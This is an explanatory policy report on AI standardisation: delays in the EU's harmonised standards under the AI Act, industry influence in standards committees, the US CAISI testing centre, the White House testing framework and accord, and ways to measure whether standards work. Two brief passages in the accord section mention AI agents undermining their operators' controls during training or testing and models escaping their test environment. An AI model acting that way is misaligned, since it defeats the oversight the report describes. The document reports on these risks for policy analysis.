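Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes more than a year of delay to a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the group that large technology companies had pushed for 42001 to serve as the Act's quality management standard. Companies that already followed 42001 would then have had little to change. Opponents replied that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. A related argument concerned ISO's definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities for profit.

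The members eventually agreed to start a new project and go through 42001 line by line, keeping whatever suited the Act. The European Commission also judged 42001 unsuitable, because it has a different purpose and uses a different concept of risk. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected companies of dragging out such disputes to keep the work at ISO. The group offers no direct evidence of this, and a company that sincerely thought 42001 was good enough would have behaved the same way.

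Other causes were technical problems that had little to do with lobbying and that a tighter schedule does not solve. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a standard normally relies on stable methods that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results, and that AI often lacks such methods. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a standard has to define how much variation is acceptable. Providers often train on data that someone else collected, so requiring complete control over the data would block legitimate products, but ignoring the data would miss a major source of failure. Models also change after sale, so drafters must decide which changes require a new assessment.

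JTC 21 was also short of writers. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, slides from around June 2025, Davenport asked for help with the section on measures of bias and for more input on dataset governance. He chairs the working group responsible for both subjects, and the deadline was about two months away. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that around twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote any of it.

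### How the delay changed the law

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the EU could have let the high-risk rules apply on time without them, leaving each provider to find its own way to show compliance. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried something like this in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They rebuilt the facial emotion recognition software from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They then assessed their version with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

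They used two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. Their first version failed because the data included too little information about race, age and other characteristics to show whether the system worked equally well for everyone. After they changed the data and the model, the system was more accurate and met the criteria for both dimensions. Even so, they concluded that such a catalogue cannot replace harmonised standards as proof of legal compliance. This was a small test on one art installation, but a company selling recruitment software would have faced the same uncertainty about compliance with far more at stake.

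Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives two practical reasons why EU lawmakers postponed the rules. Lawmakers did not expect the full set of standards until late 2026, and several member states had been slow to name the authorities and assessment bodies that would enforce the rules. Parliament and the member states had largely agreed on new dates by March 2026. They reached a deal in May, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

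Stand-alone systems for uses such as recruitment and education now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. These dates are fixed, so another delay in JTC 21 would not automatically postpone them.

The delay will affect some people for longer than 16 months. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a high-risk system already in service on the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. If a private employer starts using a recruitment tool in autumn 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the tool could sort applications for years outside the high-risk rules. An identical tool that a competitor first used the following spring would have to comply.

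The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are missing. In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to write them at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were not good enough.

### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and found a few more through conference biographies. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. The group also examined three national committees that publish their membership.

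| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academia and research | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| AFNOR (France) | – | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI (Britain) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Dutch committee | 52 | 58% | – | – |

The national figures are more reliable because they come from published lists, while the JTC 21 sample covers only some of the members. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts took part, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the number above 300. The group saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems too confident, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from it.

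In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, it found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check how many people replied or how the task group sorted them.

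How consultants are classified could explain the whole difference. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, industry's share would have been 38% instead of 55%. Either label could be right, since some consultants work for technology companies and others do not. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

Less is known about who takes part in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO, from 14 years before SC 42 first met, which found that industry and consultants together made up half of participants, academics less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3%. More recently, Corporate Europe Observatory found that SC 42's chair was a Huawei vice-president and that people from companies such as Fujitsu and Nvidia led many of its working groups. People who had worked in both SC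 42 and JTC 21 thought JTC 21 was more diverse.

Participation is also uneven between countries. ITU reports that JTC 21's experts come from more than 20 countries, but members in 34 countries have to adopt its standards, so perhaps a third of those countries send no experts. In international work, this can put poorer countries at a disadvantage. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of food safety standards, which richer countries led because they could afford to take part. Poorer food exporters then struggled to afford to meet those standards.

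### Why a seat is a poor measure of influence

A count of individuals can understate a large company's influence. National delegations hold the votes in JTC 21, and a company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described experts from one company supporting each other across delegations. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. Delegation heads must present the position their national body has agreed, but they can still influence the discussion that leads to it.

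Writing the first draft of a standard can matter more than voting on the final text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that groups often start from an empty page and ask for contributions, so a company with a ready-made internal policy can shape the standard from the start. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor for seven of the ISO/IEC texts on JTC 21's programme, and six of those texts had an editor from a company.

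The same count can also overstate what companies achieve. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and was JTC 21's editor for the same item. Large companies wanted 42001 to become the Act's quality management standard, but the members wrote a new one in a working group led by Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents small firms. The dispute took up a year.

Researchers could learn much more about influence by recording who proposed each change, whom that person worked for, and whether the group accepted it. They cannot do this now because JTC 21's working documents and minutes are confidential. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that transparency is part of the code of conduct that every participant must follow. Under the same code, however, participants who pass on information that is not in the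 official minutes must not reveal who else took part, or their affiliation, unless those people agree. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the EU's ombudswoman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and meeting records, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission objected that applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. It also argued that drafts have no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the court ruling that opened up harmonised standards does not cover drafts.

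In a letter of 30 April, the ombudswoman replied that the court had not decided whether the public interest might require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, case page, 2026). Two days later her office published its request for more openness.

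The objection about expertise is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to hide which companies they are. Publishing a list of participants' employers and clients would not exclude anyone.

### Paying for places and speeding up the work

The EU already funds four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise struggle to take part. On average they receive the following amounts each year for all their standards work, not just AI:

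- Small Business Standards, for small firms: €1.65 million
- ANEC, for consumers: €1.37 million
- ECOS, for the environment: €833,000
- ETUC, for workers: €366,000

The funding has given these organisations an active role. Small Business Standards leads the group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and its newsletter grew from about 70 direct recipients in May 2024 to around 500 subscribers by early 2026. However, none of the four can vote. An expert from another non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents. ETUC's representative, Natalia Giorgi, said that combining everyone's feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

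It is harder to show that funded places changed a standard. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of rights, but Dornier thought nobody would know until the votes were in. EN 18286 is a little evidence that they did. The Commission cited it after rejecting 42001 partly over the meaning of risk, so the new standard presumably uses the Act's meaning. But seven Commission officials also follow JTC 21's work, and they had told the committee that 42001 was unsuitable. Without the minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the funded participants or the officials persuaded the committee.

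A cheaper option for non-profits at SC 42 is to apply to become a liaison organisation, which lets them see drafts, contribute and attend experts' meetings. They have to apply separately for each working group, and Dornier warned that following the international work as well would double the resources an organisation needs.

Attempts to speed up the work can undo some of this. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. When the schedule is short, a large company can assign more staff, but a consumer group with one expert has to choose which draft to read. The newsletter also notes that anyone in a member country can comment during the public enquiry without joining a standards body, so the enquiry becomes more important for small groups as the other stages shrink. For six of the most delayed drafts, the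 enquiry may also be the last chance to comment, since CEN and CENELEC plan to drop the final vote if it goes well.

Committees can also save time by publishing a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. The best result so far is the British cybersecurity code, which became an ETSI specification within about three months, though much of the slow work was done before ETSI received the text.

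The EU asked independent chairs, not standards committees, to draw up a code of practice for its first rules on general-purpose models. The first draft came out in late November 2024. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the legal duties have applied since August 2025, so those rules did not have to wait for JTC 21. But Corporate Europe Observatory criticised the drafting process for giving model providers their own workshops with the chairs, which other interested groups could not attend, so a faster process can have the same problem with participation as a slow one.

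Some developers prefer to publish an open protocol, let people use it, and take it to a standards body later. This approach suits the rules by which AI agents connect to tools, because a protocol that does not work soon loses its users. It suits fairness standards less well, because a rejected job applicant cannot switch to another protocol. No consensus standard for agents existed by summer 2026, so there are no results to judge yet.

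Publishing more documents quickly could also add to the confusion. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow. These companies need a few texts that their customers and regulators all accept.

### The case for slow consensus

Supporters of consensus argue that people are more likely to use a standard if they had a say in it. European standards organisations, trade unions and small-business groups have all made this argument when asking for broader participation. The claim is plausible, but there is little evidence either way.

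There is better evidence that more time can prevent errors. The standards were originally due in early 2025, and in February 2025 the Commission found that the drafts had the wrong level of detail and fit together poorly. If JTC 21 had published them on schedule, companies might have based their compliance work on faulty texts. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been quickest, but that standard focuses on risks to the organisation.

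But SC 42 had approved 42001 by consensus too, after more than three years of work. According to the expert who sat on both committees, nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. More time helps a committee find mistakes its members can recognise, but it helps much less when most of them share the same interests, as with the ISO test for ship paint, whose authors mostly worked for paint producers. Broader participation may therefore improve a standard more than another round of comments from the same people.

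JTC 21's current work could help test whether the final vote on a standard catches errors. A small group is finishing the six delayed drafts by a shorter route that skips this vote, while the committee's other drafts for the same law follow the normal route. Two or three years after publication, researchers could count the corrections each standard had needed and the formal objections that governments or the European Parliament had raised. They could also give several assessors the same AI system and see whether those using the faster standards disagreed more often. They would have to account for the fact that the most delayed drafts were probably also the hardest to write. If the six still did as well as the others, it would be difficult to defend the final vote as a way of catching errors.

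To test how the shorter deadlines affected participation, researchers would need the record of comments, with affiliations. They could then see whether small organisations submitted fewer comments, and whether the committee accepted a smaller share of those they did submit. CEN and CENELEC could release those records without publishing the drafts, and could replace people's names with the type of organisation they work for.

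## Do the priorities change what governments test and what companies do?

Even a well-written standard from a broad committee achieves little if governments and companies don't change what they do. The most useful evidence on governments comes from the United States, because NIST writes guidelines, contributes to standards and houses the team that tests advanced models. The American case also shows how hard it is for a standards institute to stay independent when its tests matter to national security.

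### A small centre with changing leadership

CAISI, the NIST testing centre, receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The two outlets may have counted different things.

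The centre had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often handed over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the model itself could do. In May 2026 the centre also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing in classified settings as well.

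CAISI's leadership has been less steady. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, replaced him and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

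In June, between these two departures, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The centre kept publishing advice. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported that its practices for incidents during training and testing came out on 16 October, and NIST released the centre's draft on uplift studies on 24 November. In autumn 2026, then, the centre was advising others on testing while keeping its own results private. Developers can use that advice, but it does not help a hospital choose between two models or let a standards committee see what happened when the centre applied its own methods. The halt seems to be limited to the centre's assessments of advanced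 models, since NIST's AITE testbed is supposed to have a public leaderboard.

### Whether anyone acts on the tests

A test can influence a government's decision without being published. The best opportunity to see this came in summer 2026, when the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But the centre's evaluations appear to have had little influence, and Transformer reported that the centre was only peripherally involved. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No official or company is legally required to listen to the centre.

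Transformer also compared the safety documents that developers publish with new models. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This difference is suggestive, but developers choose what to list, and the centre may have reported findings that a company could not publish.

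The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

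The British institute gives some support to the second group. It has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In Transformer's view, it has more influence across government than its American counterpart. A testing team can therefore be close to political leaders and still be useful. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether this closeness has affected the findings. The Associated Press gave no example of an altered result, but outsiders have no way to find one while the reports stay private.

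Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, raised a different concern with the Associated Press. He thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and that this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Several of those subjects are on NIST's list of trustworthy qualities. If he is right, security work affects a standards institute's priorities even when nobody interferes with its tests.

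Congress could make the centre harder to sideline. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for a law making it a permanent unit of NIST. Such a law would protect the centre's existence but not, by itself, its budget or its right to publish.

### The unpublished testing framework

The government's main testing scheme for advanced models gives NIST a minor part. President Trump set it up on 2 June in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has three steps:

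1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

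All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. They must consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not require them to follow any NIST guideline or ISO standard.

The White House announced in August that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House has not published the framework, although it is unclassified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company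 had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive.

Others have tried to get the document. The Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House to release it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

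There are good reasons to keep part of the scheme secret. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A columnist in Semafor's *View* defended the decision by arguing that the science of AI safety is so young that there is not yet much to hide, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

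These arguments support keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the threshold. They are weaker for the framework, which the White House does not treat as classified. The government could say how many tasks the benchmark has, how many attempts each model gets and how it calculates the margin of error, all without revealing a question. CAISI's draft advice on benchmarks, AI 800-2, was meant to encourage that kind of reporting, but outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's testers follow it.

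The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. If the agency makes a mistake, nobody else with the right expertise is in a position to catch it. The Federation proposes that research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, since they have secure facilities and take no money from developers. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor would take time, and the window is only 30 days.

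The scheme is also narrow. The benchmark covers only cyber operations, and Semafor noted that people familiar with the plan told Politico that only the most advanced American models would be vetted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if big developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find problems. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds and leaves open who will have the resources to build the benchmark.

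MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter of 3 August in which five Democratic senators called the administration's approach to restricting models ad hoc and unpredictable, and asked for a framework set out in law. They argued that foreign customers may turn to Chinese models if they think access to American ones could end without warning. This is a commercial argument for standards, since a company can plan around a published test, even a strict one.

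### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord has four layers of controls, and CNA (2026) reported that the White House announced dates for them on 3 December.

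| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
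| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Neither the accord nor the December dates seem to be based on an existing standard. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes the main clauses, and none of them names a NIST or ISO document. CNA's account of the December meeting does not mention one either. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not specify a single testing method or appoint a common auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices themselves.

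Each company therefore sets its own minimum standards, due in January, so the six companies could set six different minimums. The companies had about four months from signing, which is too short for a committee to write a new standard, but they could borrow from existing documents. The October practices from CAISI, the NSA and CISA cover agents that undermine their operators' controls during training or testing, which is close to the accord's clause on hacking. If the January standards use the agencies' definition of a control incident, that will be some evidence that NIST's work has reached the largest developers.

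Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, called the accord a significant positive step because every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audit and review. Supporters can also point out that it covers training as well as testing before release, and that it gives directors a formal responsibility.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described the accord as a turn towards self-policing, only months after the June order set up a government review. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that the accord leaves the role of government testers unclear if the largest companies are building their own evaluation teams and hiring outside ones.

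Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them. It could also agree to examine only a few minor risks, and customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

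ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, already covers part of this problem. It would have been a reasonable place to start, although it was not written for assessing whether an advanced model can escape its test environment. Its absence from the accord suggests that finishing a relevant standard does not guarantee its use, even when the companies involved have promised an audit.

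### What companies have adopted

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest AI standard to track, because organisations can be certified against it. In July 2024, seven months after the standard came out, the British accreditation body UKAS was still working on its scheme for accrediting certifiers. It accredited BSI in January 2026, which BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, called a world first. The priorities of standards bodies clearly affected the market here, since those bodies took up certification early and firms now sell it.

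A count of certificates would show how many organisations had paid for an audit and passed it, but not how many had changed what they do, because a company with good processes may only need to document them. It also would not show which systems the audits covered, since an organisation can be certified for only one part of its business. Use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is harder to count because researchers have to ask companies whether they apply it. One company may answer yes because a manager has read the framework, and another because it has reorganised its whole development process around it.

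Answers to such questions also depend on who is asked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature way to govern autonomous agents. The questions differed, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but outsiders may well think companies are better prepared than the companies themselves do.

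Insurers could give companies a stronger reason to adopt standards. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider which standards a customer has been audited against and use the audit report to speed up their assessment. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could encourage them to make certain standards a minimum condition for cover. These are proposals, and insurers do not usually work this way now. There is a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

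Companies may choose private standards like that one instead. Desai reports that an American accountants' association and AIUC now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls. The package includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. A buyer worried about agents might reasonably prefer the private scheme to a 42001 certificate, though a private standard does not have to go through a public enquiry or a vote by national bodies.

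Judging from China's testing requirements and the EU's AI Act, laws seem to have affected companies more than voluntary adoption has. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules, which happened because the standards were late, is probably the clearest case so far of a standards programme changing what companies have to do.

### From adoption to benefit

None of this shows that organisations that follow AI standards have fewer failures. Autischer and colleagues' test on the art installation provides a little direct evidence that a structured assessment can improve a system, but they were researchers who wanted to find out whether the method worked. A company that only needs a certificate for a sales contract may do the assessment less carefully.

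NIST paid for a proposal on how to measure the benefits of AI standards development and published it as contractor report GCR 26-069. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) writes that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. NIST's advisory committee had recommended in February 2024 that the agency set up a project to create one. Lane offers a way of thinking about the problem but says that a fully specified method is beyond the scope of her paper. The paper contains no results on whether any AI standard has worked.

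Her starting point is a "theory of change", an explicit account of how a standard is supposed to lead to its goals. NIST's planned standard on documentation might look like this:

- The inputs are the time and money of NIST's staff and the outside experts.
- The activities are consultation, drafting and voting.
- The output is a published standard with templates.
- The outcome is that buyers can compare models more quickly and choose more suitable ones.
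- The goals are more trust in AI and more innovation.

Writing the steps down lets evaluators decide in advance what to measure at each one and helps them explain a failure. Lane notes that companies may ignore a standard because they have not heard of it, which better publicity could fix, or because it does not suit their needs, which the committee should have dealt with when it set its goals.

The next task is to find out what would have happened without the standard. Lane's running example is data integration, where software combines records from different sources and has to decide which ones refer to the same person. Suppose 20 hospitals buy software that follows a new standard for this task, and their errors fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000 records. Another 20 hospitals buy software that does not follow it, and over the same period their errors fall from 10 to 8, because all the products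 are improving. The first group improved by 4 errors, but 2 of those would probably have happened anyway. The estimated effect of the standard is

(10 − 6) − (10 − 8) = 2 errors per 1,000 records.

Evaluators can only do this calculation if somebody measured the errors before the standard came out, so Lane wants the evaluation planned during development. They also need a fair comparison group. If the first 20 hospitals chose the standard because they already had better data staff, those staff may account for some of the remaining 2.

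Assigning organisations at random would solve this, but Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while studies that use existing data can be quite cheap. Organisations in the control group could also read the standard, since it is public. A cheaper trial might offer free training or a free audit to a random half of the small firms that apply, and compare the two halves a year later. That would measure the effect of helping firms adopt the standard, which is what a standards institute can control.

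Some effects would be hard to measure even then. A safety standard also benefits people who never buy the product, so evaluators have to agree on how to count that benefit. Standards can do harm too, for example when a government uses one to keep out foreign products, and a study of adopters alone would miss that. AI changes quickly, and Lane points out that standards will often come after the technology is on the market. By then there may be no clean baseline to measure.

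The European rules may allow a useful comparison without a trial, because recruitment tools already in service on 2 December 2027 can remain exempt. Researchers could test tools launched shortly before and shortly after that date for accuracy and for gaps between groups of applicants. Companies with weak products have a reason to launch them early, so the two sets of tools would differ from the start. To account for this, researchers would need test results from before the rules took effect, and someone would have to begin collecting them in 2027.
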